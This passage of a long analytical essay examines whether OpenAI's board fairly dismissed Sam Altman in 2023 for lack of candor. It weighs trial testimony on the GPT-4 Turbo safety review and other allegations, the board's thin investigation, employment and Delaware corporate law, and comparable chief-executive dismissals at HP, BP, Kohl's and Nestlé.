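A kinder reading of most of these complaints is that Altman was avoiding conflict. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the management style that Sutskever and Murati complained about as "conflict-averse", and Altman has said that he tended, especially early in his career, "to be too much of a conflict avoider". A manager who hates to disappoint people will agree with Sutskever and Pachocki separately, leave Amodei's ultimatum unanswered, and hope the problem goes away before his colleagues compare notes. When they do, they conclude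 that he lied to one of them, and perhaps that he wanted them to fight.

Ambition probably explains some of the rest. These executives were competing for influence at a company they believed might build the most important technology in history. Sutskever wrote a similar memo criticizing Brockman, so he evidently didn't think Altman was the only problem at the top. He had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and testified that he was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". People in that frame of mind tend to notice slights and keep records of them. Some of the incidents in Sutskever's and Amodei's papers are very small, including one job offered to two people and conflicting stories about who should appear on a live stream.

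The kinder reading explains the contradictory promises better than it explains what Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo. Murati described him as reporting a specific decision by a specific department, rather than vaguely agreeing with her about the review, and that department's head did not recognize the decision. A wish to avoid an argument might explain why someone would say such a thing, but it would not make it true. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman responded in court to the charge that he was deceptive by saying, "I have heard people say that".

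### Coaching or dismissal?

Apart from GPT-4 Turbo, the executives mostly described faults that executive coaches are hired to fix. They said Altman put off hard decisions, told people what they wanted to hear and went around his deputy. A board can, and sometimes should, dismiss a chief executive for managing badly, even if he was honest. But it would normally tell him about the problem first and give him time to improve.

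Murati's 2022 list of feedback is the closest thing to an attempt to coach Altman. It doesn't seem to have worked, since she was still complaining of chaos a year later. But Altman could ignore a subordinate's feedback and keep his job, so its failure is weak evidence of how he would have responded to the same points from directors who could fire him.

Sutskever thought that the stakes at OpenAI called for a higher standard. Reuters reported that he told the court nobody could reach a "grand goal", such as building safe AGI, with a leader who behaved as Altman did. This argument has some merit, because researchers who cannot trust what their boss tells them about one another will struggle to agree on decisions such as holding back a model. But almost any fault in a manager makes an ambitious project harder, so without some limit the argument would justify removing most founders.

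### When misleading staff means misleading the board

A better argument for dismissal is that directors rely on the chief executive's deputies for information, as well as on him. If Murati had believed Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, the model would have skipped the panel. If Toner had then asked why, Murati would have told her in good faith that the lawyers had cleared it. Toner would have been misled without Altman saying anything to the board.

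Poor management makes a company slower and less pleasant to work in, but a lie to a subordinate becomes a candor problem when the people who inform the board no longer know the truth or no longer dare to tell it. The lie then reaches the board through them. One way to sort the complaints is to ask whether each deception, had it succeeded, would have given the directors a false picture of something they had to oversee.

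The directors clearly would have been misled about GPT-4 Turbo, but Amodei's unanswered demand would not have misled them about anything. The conflicting statements to Sutskever and Pachocki concerned the board because Sutskever was one of its six directors. Altman was presumably talking to him as chief scientist, but Sutskever could not set aside what he had heard when he acted as a director. If Altman misled him about how the company would be run, a director was misinformed about it.

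Setting executives against one another can also make it harder for a board to check what a chief executive says. Directors who doubt his account will usually ask someone else in the company. If he has told each of his deputies a different story, they will repeat those stories in good faith, and he can attribute any complaint to jealousy. Outsiders can't easily tell whether executives are quarreling because they are ambitious or because their boss has misled them, which is why the charitable account of Altman is so hard to rule out.

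Fear is even harder for a board to detect, because it keeps people from coming forward. Sutskever sent his memo by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". As a co-founder and director, Sutskever had more protection than almost anyone else at OpenAI, yet he did not feel able to raise his complaint in front of the full board. This is good evidence of how much he distrusted Altman, but weaker evidence that his distrust was justified.

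Still, the directors had a fair amount of information by the autumn of 2023. Murati had shared her doubts with board members, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts, and she, Toner and Sutskever had begun to document what Altman did. When Murati asked Kwon a question, he contradicted Altman in writing. The safety panel reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman has been "forthright with me and the other board members", according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Taylor is much less able to vouch for what Altman told the people who brief the directors.

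The reporting lines, then, were strained but still worked, and the directors could have used them to check on Altman. They would have relied on Murati to keep verifying what her boss told her and to keep telling them when it was wrong.

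## How well had the board tested the allegations?

Directors should check an accusation more carefully before firing a chief executive than before warning him. An undeserved warning does an honest executive little harm, but an undeserved dismissal takes away his job and, if the accusation is public, damages his reputation. The company also loses a leader it should have kept.

If wrongly dismissing a reliable chief executive is, for example, four times as bad as wrongly keeping an unreliable one, directors should dismiss him only if they are more than 80 percent sure that he is unreliable. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they need only be more than 50 percent sure. OpenAI's directors believed the company might build the most important technology in history, so they could reasonably have thought that keeping an unreliable chief executive was the worse mistake and set a threshold below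 50 percent. They would still have needed to make easy checks, because a ten-minute call that might change a director's decision is worth making whatever the threshold.

### What the directors knew for themselves

Some of the complaints needed hardly any checking, because the directors had firsthand knowledge of them. They knew that nobody had told them about the launch of ChatGPT, and that Altman had not mentioned owning the Startup Fund, which they learned in an email exchange that included him. His attempt to ease D'Angelo off the board began with an email to all the directors.

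To test the two alleged false statements, the directors had to compare what Altman said with the facts. He had told the board itself that the safety panel had approved three GPT-4 features, and the panel presumably kept a record of its approvals. He had also allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board. McCauley knew what she had said and Sutskever knew what Altman had told him, so the four directors who voted for removal could settle the matter among themselves. By his 2025 deposition, Sutskever remembered discussing Toner's possible departure with Altman but no longer remembered the specifics.

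The test of GPT-4 in India was harder to judge because the directors needed to know when Altman had learned of it, and he was the obvious person to ask.

The board also had documents, many of them screenshots. A screenshot is good evidence that somebody wrote the words in it, but much weaker evidence of what happened beforehand, such as what Kwon had told Altman about GPT-4 Turbo. In the testimony Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view, but added "that we saw screenshots to that effect". She did not say what the evidence was in any of her other five answers.

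### One source for most of the memo

Sutskever testified that one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him whether he had screenshots. Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots in his memo. He said he had been "pretty careful" about what he included, and had wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence.

OpenAI's lawyer then asked Sutskever whom he had checked the memo's claims with. The claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out came from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, by way of Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap. Nor had he spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to Yoon about the alleged retaliation against Murati. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, which Murati had told him too. When the lawyer asked why he had never checked this with Brockman, a fellow board member,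 he said, "It didn't occur to me."

The memo suggested people to talk to, including colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and listed another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder, and he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to contact any of these people.

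The GPT-4 Turbo allegation shows why the board's claims needed checking. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position, but he had heard it only second-hand. Accounts still differed at the trial. Murati, the source of the story, testified that she made sure the review took place. The next day, Piedmont Exedra reports, Musk's lawyer put to Schizer, the governance expert, a version in which Altman had released the model without any safety review. Asking Kwon or the panel in 2023 would have established which parts of the story were true.

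Sutskever said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", and that second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". He had some reason to play down his own memo, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But his answers about whom he had and had not contacted are probably reliable, because they were embarrassing to him. He also said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode.

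The board had better evidence than the memo alone, because Murati also spoke to the directors herself. Field quotes Toner describing those conversations as "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". On GPT-4 Turbo, the directors could therefore hear from someone who had taken part. But Sutskever and Murati were not independent witnesses to most of what the memo described. They had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", as Reuters reported from Sutskever's court testimony. He was also repeating her account of many incidents, so a director who treated his version of those as confirmation of hers would have counted the same evidence twice.

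The directors also seem not to have established whether Murati would stand by her account in public. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the firing and seemed uninterested in telling her staff about her part in it. Within days, Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter threatening to leave. Her change of sides does not make her evidence false, and she later repeated much of it under oath, but the directors had relied on a witness who would not support them after the firing.

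### What a fair inquiry requires

Courts have often considered how employers should act on disputed accusations when they lack a court's powers. California's leading case is *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 1998. Two employees of an insurance brokerage accused Ralph Cotran, a senior vice-president, of sexual harassment. The company's president went over the accusations with him in person, and a manager read him the women's statements. The company then suspended him while the manager interviewed 21 people over two weeks, including five at his request. She concluded that he had more likely than not harassed the women, and the president fired him.

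Cotran sued, and a jury decided that he had not committed the alleged misconduct and awarded him $1.78 million. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should instead have asked the jury whether the company had reached its conclusion honestly, "after an appropriate investigation", and for reasons that were not arbitrary or a pretext. The company needed substantial evidence for its conclusion, and its investigation had to give the employee notice of the alleged misconduct and a chance to respond.

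The court did not require anything like a trial. It quoted an English judge who wrote in 1911 that decision-makers must "fairly listen to both sides" but may gather information however they think best. It also accepted that employers need wide latitude in judging senior managers, whose work depends on qualities such as personality and the ability to motivate people. Justice Stanley Mosk added that the employee must have a real chance to respond, not a "charade of due process" by an employer who had already decided.

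British judges had set a similar test twenty years earlier in British Home Stores v Burchell (1978), after a department-store chain dismissed a worker for suspected misconduct. According to a later judgment on BAILII, a free database of British case law, the test requires the employer to honestly believe that the misconduct happened, have reasonable grounds for believing it, and have carried out a reasonable investigation. LCCSA's *Lovie Ltd v Anderson* (1998), a solicitors' association's note on a later case, adds that the employee should have a chance to state his position, though whether that requires an interview depends on the circumstances.

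Both cases are useful benchmarks for fairness, and they require no more than a careful employer would want to do anyway. But neither governs what happened at OpenAI. Cotran applies where an employer has implicitly promised to dismiss someone only for good cause, and OpenAI's bylaws allowed the board to dismiss its officers without cause. Burchell concerns unfair dismissal claims under British law.

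### How the board measures up

The directors almost certainly believed what they said about Altman. Toner and McCauley repeated it under oath two years later, and WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement had accurately given the board's reasons, according to OpenAI's published summary. Sutskever changed sides, but Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and he did not say he had stopped believing his memo.

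The directors' own knowledge gave them decent grounds for saying that Altman was "not consistently candid" with the board. The memo's claim that he showed "a consistent pattern of lying" had much weaker support, because it rested heavily on incidents that nobody seems to have checked. The board announced the milder charge, which the directors could at least roughly vouch for.

The board's investigation was poor. Sutskever, who was himself a director, said that the process that preceded the removal "was rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". Although he testified in court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, he had spent that time collecting complaints without asking the other people involved.

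The British test requires only as much investigation as was reasonable in the circumstances, which were difficult because the independent directors did not work at OpenAI. Sutskever believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and said McCauley was at the company's offices about as often as the board met. Nobody could expect them to match WilmerHale, which spent about three months on its review, interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. But Cotran's employer conducted 21 interviews in two weeks when investigating a regional manager. OpenAI's board could have had a lawyer talk to Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon and look up the safety panel's decisions. That would probably have taken a few days and might have settled what happened with both GPT-4 Turbo and the three GPT-4 features.

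The directors may have done more checking than Sutskever knew about, since they could have made calls without him. We should therefore be careful about holding gaps in the public record against them. Similarly, British employers have not had to prove since 1980 that their grounds and investigation were reasonable, as the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *British Telecommunications PLC v Daniels* explains. But WilmerHale interviewed members of the prior board and found that the board had acted without a full inquiry.

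The board's most obvious failure was giving Altman no chance to respond. Field reports that the four directors signed his dismissal on 16 November, the day before the announcement, so nothing he said on the 17th could have affected the decision. Early the following Monday, Murati texted him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". By Altman's account, they had refused to explain those reasons to him. The directors feared that he would suppress an inquiry if he heard about it. That may be a reason to gather evidence quietly, but it is a weaker reason to sign his dismissal before asking him anything.

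### Would hearing him have changed anything?

When an employer has dismissed someone unfairly, British tribunals often have to estimate the chance that a fair process would have led to the same result, and they may reduce the compensation to match. They call this a Polkey deduction, after a van driver whose manager made him redundant on the spot.

That chance looks high in Altman's case if the same four directors had heard him, because by Toner's account they had already stopped believing his explanations. A hearing before them might have been close to the charade that Mosk warned about.

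But even an explanation the directors did not believe could have given them something to check. If Altman had said that he thought the panel had approved all three features, they could have asked him who told him so, then asked that person. If he had said that Kwon gave him the impression that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review, they could have asked Kwon about it. His answers would have been most useful to an investigator who had not already lost faith in him.

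Altman would also have needed time to prepare. Cotran later claimed to have had affairs with both of his accusers, but he had not mentioned this when the company confronted him because he felt "ambushed". An executive who first hears five or six accusations on a video call is likely to answer badly too, even if he is honest.

OpenAI's directors did not treat Altman fairly, though they may have been right about him. Whether an employer acts fairly does not depend on whether it is right, so Cotran's employer may have been wrong about him and still have treated him fairly.

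### Did the directors need the memo at all?

The directors' best reply is that they did not need Sutskever's memo, because they had years of experience with Altman themselves. McCauley testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she could know that without interviewing Lightcap or Yoon. Of the six incidents she confirmed, the directors had firsthand experience of all of two, the launch of ChatGPT and the deadlock over adding a safety expert to the board, and of part of each of three others. Only the one about GPT-4 Turbo came wholly from executives. In testimony carried by Slashdot, Toner likewise listed Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight separately from the concerns two members of his management team had raised.

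This is a good reply on the question of the directors' confidence in Altman. A board can know that it no longer believes its chief executive without proving that he lied. But the directors' own experience best supported the charges of omission, which were mostly the less serious ones. They needed the panel's records to show that he had lied about the GPT-4 approvals, and accounts from his executives to show that he had lied to those executives. McCauley also told the court that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonesty. That would be serious if true, but the directors could know it only from what others told them.

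The three independent directors had not acted on their own experience alone. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that the firing started with a conversation in which Sutskever told her about his serious concerns. The three made up only half the board, so they could not have removed Altman without him. It was sensible of them to take their own doubts more seriously once a senior insider shared them. But if they acted because of his support, it mattered whether he had checked what he was telling them.

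### The directors' own motives

Several of those who voted had reasons to want Altman removed, and an outsider might have noticed gaps in the evidence that they overlooked. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year when he wrote the memo. People who have reached a conclusion tend not to look hard for evidence against it, which may be why it never occurred to him to call Kwon.

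Toner's conflict was more direct, because Altman was trying to get her off the board when she voted to dismiss him. If her account of April 2023 is right, he had also tried to push out D'Angelo. The firing could easily be seen as directors acting first to keep their seats.

Sutskever's testimony makes that story less convincing. He said he had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley before the discussions about Altman began. He thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported removing her, so he was hardly part of her faction. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, Zilis also testified that several incidents had made her concerned about Altman's candor, although she considered him a friend. She has ties to Musk, but she had left the board before the firing, so she was not defending a seat on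 it in November 2023.

OpenAI's lawyer hinted that Toner was also motivated by sympathy for Anthropic. She asked Sutskever about Toner's association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. Sutskever also testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the director most in favor of it. He did not know which side had approached the other, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. This testimony is weak evidence about why Toner voted to fire Altman. OpenAI had just lost its chief executive and was in danger of losing most of its staff, so the directors had reason to consider almost any rescue, including one by a rival.

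A board cannot disqualify every director whom the chief executive has tried to remove, because he could then protect himself from dismissal by trying to remove enough of them. A conflict like Toner's is a reason to have someone else test the evidence. She could also have abstained from the vote on dismissing Altman. At an ordinary board meeting, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley could apparently still have outvoted Altman and Brockman and dismissed him as chief executive, though they would have needed her vote to remove him from the board.

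## Is misleading the board a normal ground for removing a chief executive?

If OpenAI's directors were right that Altman had misled them about several things they needed to know, many company directors would regard that alone as a reason to remove him. In their view, once a chief executive deceives his board, it can't rely on what he says without checking it, even if he is good at everything else. Company law supports this view up to a point, and so do several well-known dismissals.

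### Why directors need a truthful chief executive

Directors can monitor a company only if its officers keep them informed, as Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, explained ten months before Altman was fired. His opinion in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) quotes a law professor's estimate that boards meet six to ten times a year, whereas senior officers deal with the company continuously.

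Because directors depend on officers in this way, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* protects a director who relies in good faith on officers' reports, and OpenAI's bylaws repeated that protection. But it is hard to rely in good faith on someone after concluding that he misleads you. Laster drew on an older principle that boards may assume employees are honest "absent grounds to suspect deception". By November 2023, OpenAI's directors believed they had such grounds. If Altman had then told them that a new model was safe, they could not simply have taken his word for it and blamed him if it proved unsafe.

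A board can work around most of a chief executive's weaknesses. If he is careless with money, it can appoint a strong finance director, and if he is hard on staff, it can appoint a gentler deputy. Dishonesty toward the board is harder to work around, because the directors would depend partly on him to find out whether the fix was working.

None of this obliges a board to fire anyone. According to Laster, people who owe a company a duty of loyalty may breach it if they learn of serious misconduct and dismiss it or fail to investigate. OpenAI's directors were therefore legally expected to act on their suspicions, but an investigation would have met that expectation. Delaware law holds directors liable for poor oversight only if they act in bad faith, so a good-faith decision to warn Altman and watch him more closely would have carried little legal risk.

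### The power to remove an officer

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, like many large American companies. The Delaware Code doesn't list grounds for removing a chief executive. It lets the bylaws or the board set officers' terms, and OpenAI's bylaws let the board remove officers with or without cause. Delaware law therefore allows a board to remove a chief executive for misleading it, but also for other reasons, such as losing faith in his strategy.

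Delaware's courts protect a board's power to remove officers. In *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015), the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that let stockholders remove a company's officers, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ. The court reasoned that such a bylaw would stop directors from carrying out "one of their most important functions".

A board also does not always have to warn the chief executive. The law firm Potter Anderson's *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* summarizes a 2014 Delaware Supreme Court decision about a chief executive who complained that his board had planned his removal without telling him and had used deception to do it. The court held that the directors had not broken any notice requirement, because they removed him at a regular meeting. Special meetings are riskier. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb quotes an old rule that anything a board does at a special meeting is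 void if some directors did not receive due notice. That rule could have voided Altman's firing if OpenAI's directors had held a special meeting without telling Brockman, though they also had the option of acting in writing without a meeting.

These decisions support the directors' power to remove Altman, which was never their main difficulty. Whether he did something wrong by keeping information from them depends on what an officer owes a board.

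### The duty to tell the board

The McDonald's case concerned David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources. Stockholders accused him of letting sexual harassment spread through the company and of committing it himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors, not officers, had a legal duty of oversight. Laster disagreed, partly because officers are the board's agents, and an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts he has reason to know the people he works for would want.

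That duty is very close to candor as the directors understood it, and it applies even if no one has asked a question or written a rule. This weakens the defense that Altman broke no rule by not telling the board about ChatGPT. It matters more whether he had reason to know that the directors would want to hear about it. He may well have had no such reason with ChatGPT, but that would be harder to say of a GPT-4 test that had skipped the safety panel.

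Conflicts of interest have received even stricter treatment. *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Halper, Stanisci and Bieger, 2020) describes a case about John Haley, chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson. Haley was negotiating a merger with a rival, Willis, and stood to run the combined company. His directors knew that this would probably mean a raise. According to the stockholders who sued him, the directors did not know that an investor on the Willis board had shown him a pay proposal worth more than $140 million over three years. He had earned $24 million over the previous three.

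The trial court dismissed the claims, reasoning that the directors already knew about the conflict in general terms. In 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the claims. It called the duty of candor "unremitting" and held that Haley should have told the board when his conflict deepened, even though the proposal was not binding. The court relied partly on a Towers director's testimony that he would have wanted to know.

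OpenAI's directors could say much the same about the Startup Fund. But Haley stood to gain more than $100 million from the deal he was negotiating. If Altman really had no financial stake in the fund, a court might well find that what he didn't disclose was much less important.

Neither case establishes that a board should dismiss an officer who keeps things from it. Both came before the courts at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and both were about whether an officer could be liable to the company. The alleged concealment did not end Haley's career. He went on running the merged company until the end of 2021, though it had a new board and he was not accused of deceiving most of its members.

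### A board with nobody behind it

Investors were watching Haley as well as Towers's directors were. The company's shares fell nearly 9 percent on the day it announced the merger. One stockholder campaigned against the deal, two firms that advise investors on how to vote recommended rejecting it, and the pressure led to new terms that roughly doubled a special dividend for Towers's stockholders. At the time, the other directors still knew nothing about the pay proposal Haley had concealed. Investors didn't know about it either, but they were able to push for better terms because the deal already looked poor.

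Stockholders in an ordinary Delaware company can also replace a board that fails to control its chief executive, since the Delaware Code generally lets a majority of them remove directors. The code gives members the equivalent power in a corporation without stock. OpenAI's members were its directors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out for being misled. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, but they see much less of a company's daily business than its directors do.

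McCauley described this weakness in her deposition. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure when she joined in 2018, because it was meant to resist pressure from investors. That structure could work only if the leadership kept the board informed. Investors partly corrected the terms of the Towers merger, but a market would not have corrected a false report about the GPT-4 approvals. If anything, investors stood to gain from a faster release.

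This is a good argument for holding the chief executive of a nonprofit to a high standard of candor. It also gives the directors more reason to check their evidence before acting, because nobody can vote them out and reverse the mistake if they dismiss an honest chief executive. OpenAI's staff and investors did overrule the board, but they did so by threatening to leave and withhold money, without hearing the evidence.

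### What Schizer told the jury

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, argued for strict standards before the jury in *Musk v. Altman*. He had also been chief executive of a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. He had never testified as an expert before. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far.

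Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model later proves safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. He added that it was unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information.

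His point about the model proving safe is strong. Directors who excuse a false report because nothing went wrong teach the chief executive that he may misinform them as long as the outcome is good. His point also answers the OpenAI representative who called the GPT-4 Turbo episode "not a big deal", at least if Altman knew that what he told Murati was untrue.

But Schizer was giving opinions about facts that Molo supplied, and Murati's testimony contradicted the claim that the model had skipped its review. A board can also refuse to accept conduct without dismissing the chief executive, by ordering him to stop and punishing him if he does it again.

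OpenAI called three experts in reply. One, the Harvard law professor John Coates, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong, according to Local News Matters. His reported criticisms concerned whether the nonprofit had received fair value in its deals with Microsoft and its own for-profit arm. The other two experts testified about charities' subsidiaries and Musk's donations. None is reported to have argued that a board should tolerate unreliable information from its chief executive. The jury was only advisory, as KTVU's *Live updates* explains, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, so the court did not have to decide whether Schizer was right about Altman.

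### Four chief executives who concealed something

Boards do remove chief executives for concealment, sometimes very successful ones. The four cases below are among the best known.

| Chief executive | What he concealed | Inquiry beforehand | Terms of departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Hurd, HP, August 2010 | A close personal relationship with a marketing contractor | By lawyers, after she accused him of sexual harassment | Resigned under pressure, with about $12 million in cash plus shares |
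| Bernard Looney, BP, September 2023 | Past relationships with colleagues | Reviews with outside lawyers in 2022 and 2023 | Resigned; BP later dismissed him without notice, costing him up to £32.4 million |
| Ashley Buchanan, Kohl's, May 2025 | A personal relationship with the founder of a supplier | By outside lawyers, under the board's audit committee | Dismissed for cause; lost his share awards and had to repay part of a $2.5 million signing bonus |
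| Laurent Freixe, Nestlé, September 2025 | A romantic relationship with a direct subordinate | Two inquiries, the second with outside lawyers | Dismissed with immediate effect and no exit package |

Looney's case is the most useful to OpenAI's directors. When BP's board first looked into his relationships in 2022, after an anonymous tip, it found no breach of the company's code of conduct. It asked him to disclose his past relationships with colleagues and accepted his assurances. New allegations arrived in 2023, and he admitted that he had not been fully transparent. That December the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it, and treated this as serious misconduct. Looney lost his job and most of his outstanding pay because of what he had told the directors, not because of the relationships he had disclosed in 2022.

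Nestlé's board also gave its chief executive a chance to tell the truth. Staff raised concerns about Freixe through an internal reporting channel in the spring of 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *‘A Necessary Decision’*. The board investigated, and he denied the relationship. The concerns continued, so the chairman and the lead independent director oversaw another inquiry, this time with outside lawyers, who found evidence of the relationship. In a public statement quoted in eNCA's *Nestle sacks CEO over office relationship*, Nestlé based the dismissal on the relationship, which it said had "breached Nestle's code of business conduct". The directors did not need to rely on his denial, though it may have mattered at least as much to them.

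Hurd and Buchanan each had an undisclosed relationship that involved company money. HP's inquiry cleared Hurd of breaking its sexual-harassment policy but found that he had filed inaccurate expense reports that concealed the relationship. The sums were tiny next to his pay, and Oracle hired him as co-president a month later, so some serious businesspeople thought HP had overreacted. Kohl's found that Buchanan, who had been chief executive for less than four months, had directed business to the supplier on highly unusual terms and approved a multimillion-dollar consulting agreement that also involved the supplier's founder.

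Boards that removed a chief executive for concealment have differed a great deal in how harshly they did it. HP let Hurd leave with a large payment, whereas Kohl's took back money it had already given Buchanan. McDonald's first negotiated an exit with its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, and later sued him over what he had concealed.

Freixe was also easier to dismiss than Altman because Nestlé's share price had been slipping under him, as Fortune (2025) noted, and the board had a successor ready in Philipp Navratil, a longtime Nestlé executive who ran Nespresso. Hurd's departure is a fairer comparison in this respect, since investors admired him and HP's shares fell almost 9 percent over three days when the news broke. HP's directors removed him anyway, which suggests that a board may reasonably accept a substantial loss to remove a chief executive it does not trust. However, HP's staff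 did not threaten to resign over the decision, as OpenAI's did.

### How often does lying end in dismissal?

Famous dismissals are a biased sample of misconduct cases, because people remember the ones that ended in dismissal. To find out how often boards remove chief executives for bad behavior, we also need cases in which the chief executive kept his job.

*Scoundrels in the C-Suite*, a 2016 paper by the Stanford researchers Larcker and Tayan, looked for conduct that was questionable but not clearly illegal. They searched news coverage from 2000 to 2015 for the words "CEO" or "chairman" near any of 72 terms, including "lying", "manipulate" and "withhold", and kept the 38 incidents that had received more than ten separate news references.

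Lying was the largest category, with 13 cases (34 percent). These chief executives had misled the board or shareholders about personal matters such as a drunk-driving offense, a criminal record or their qualifications. The other cases involved affairs with subordinates or contractors, questionable use of company funds, abusive behavior and offensive public statements.

The chief executive lost his job in 22 cases, or 58 percent of all the incidents. The researchers counted a resignation as a termination if it coincided with the first reports of misconduct or followed public pressure on the board. Questionable use of money was the only kind of misconduct that almost always led to dismissal. Some chief executives who lied were dismissed and others kept their jobs, and boards disagreed even about something as simple as a false claim on a résumé.

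In about a third of the 38 cases, the board took some other step, such as removing the chief executive from the board, taking away the title of chairman or cutting his bonus. More than half the boards opened an independent review. Two of the dismissed executives later got their jobs back, one after a year and the other after three, while Altman got his back in less than a week.

On these figures, boards often remove a chief executive for lying, but not always. OpenAI's case also fell outside the category in which dismissal was nearly certain, because the company said in an internal memo that the firing had nothing to do with "our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", as Axios reported. That denial seems inconsistent with the directors' later complaints about safety reviews. It also made the firing look less justified to anyone comparing it with dismissals at other companies.

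The lies in the study were about personal matters, whereas Altman's alleged false statements were about OpenAI's business and who should supervise it. Falsely claiming a degree shows that a chief executive is willing to lie. Falsely reporting that a safety panel has approved a product shows the same thing and also misinforms the directors about a product they are supposed to oversee. If boards may dismiss someone for lying about a degree, they may surely do so for lying about the panel's approval. But that lie is harder to prove than one about a degree, which a university can check in one phone call.

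The 58 percent is also a poor guide to what boards do in general, because the study includes only cases that reached the newspapers. Larcker and Tayan acknowledge that nobody knows how many similar incidents boards handle in private. Suppose there were two private cases for every one in the news. The true rate of dismissal could then be anywhere from about 19 percent (22 out of 114), if the chief executive kept his job in all the private cases, to about 86 percent (98 out of 114), if he quietly left in all of them.

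Cases that stay private probably include both chief executives who kept their jobs and ones who left. A board that settles for a stern conversation has no reason to announce it, but a company may also not disclose why its chief executive left. Stryker, a medical-device company, at first said that its chief executive had stepped down "for family reasons", and he is in the study's sample only because reports of his affair with a former employee came out later.

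More recently, the consultancy PwC, which used to track chief executives at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies, found that 39 percent of those forced out in 2018 left over ethical lapses, up from 26 percent in 2017. Boards had evidently become less forgiving, or at least more willing to give misconduct as the reason. But the figure includes scandals in which employees other than the chief executive had misbehaved. It also covers only chief executives who were forced out, so it doesn't show how often one who misleads his board loses his job.

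### A provable breach and a disputed pattern

The companies that dismissed Looney, Buchanan and Freixe could each state the reason briefly and support it with evidence, and the same was more or less true of Hurd's dismissal. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the OpenAI board was concerned about a pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Codes of conduct don't define such a pattern as a violation, and many parts of it were open to dispute.

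Companies' public explanations for firing a chief executive may not include all of their directors' reasons. A critic who relies on those explanations is therefore only partly right to conclude that OpenAI's board acted abnormally by firing Altman on a general impression, when other boards wait until they can show that a chief executive has broken a rule.

Companies have good reasons to cite a provable breach even when distrust has been building for years. A breach is easier to explain to investors and to defend in court, and it may allow the company to withhold severance. Directors who have stopped believing their chief executive may therefore wait for him to break a written rule, and then announce only that. Others will agree on a resignation. In both cases, newspapers would not report that a disputed pattern of conduct led to the departure. The rarity of publicly known cases is therefore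 only weak evidence that boards seldom act on their distrust, though it is stronger evidence that they seldom announce it as OpenAI's board did.

More importantly, OpenAI's directors never put their questions to Altman directly as part of an inquiry, as the boards of Looney and Freixe did. Those two men gave answers that turned out to be false or incomplete, which gave their directors much better evidence than they had started with. An omission or a remark in a meeting can be an oversight or a misunderstanding, but it is hard to explain away a false answer to a board that has said it is investigating. If OpenAI's directors had questioned Altman in this way, he might have reassured them with true answers or given them a case much like BP's with false ones.

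The allegation about the GPT-4 approvals suited that approach because the directors could have checked Altman's answer against the safety panel's records. If he knew that two of the three approvals were missing when he claimed to have them all, most boards would have recognized that as a ground for removal, even without the allegations about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund to show a pattern.

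## Must the penalty fit the fault, or is lost confidence enough?

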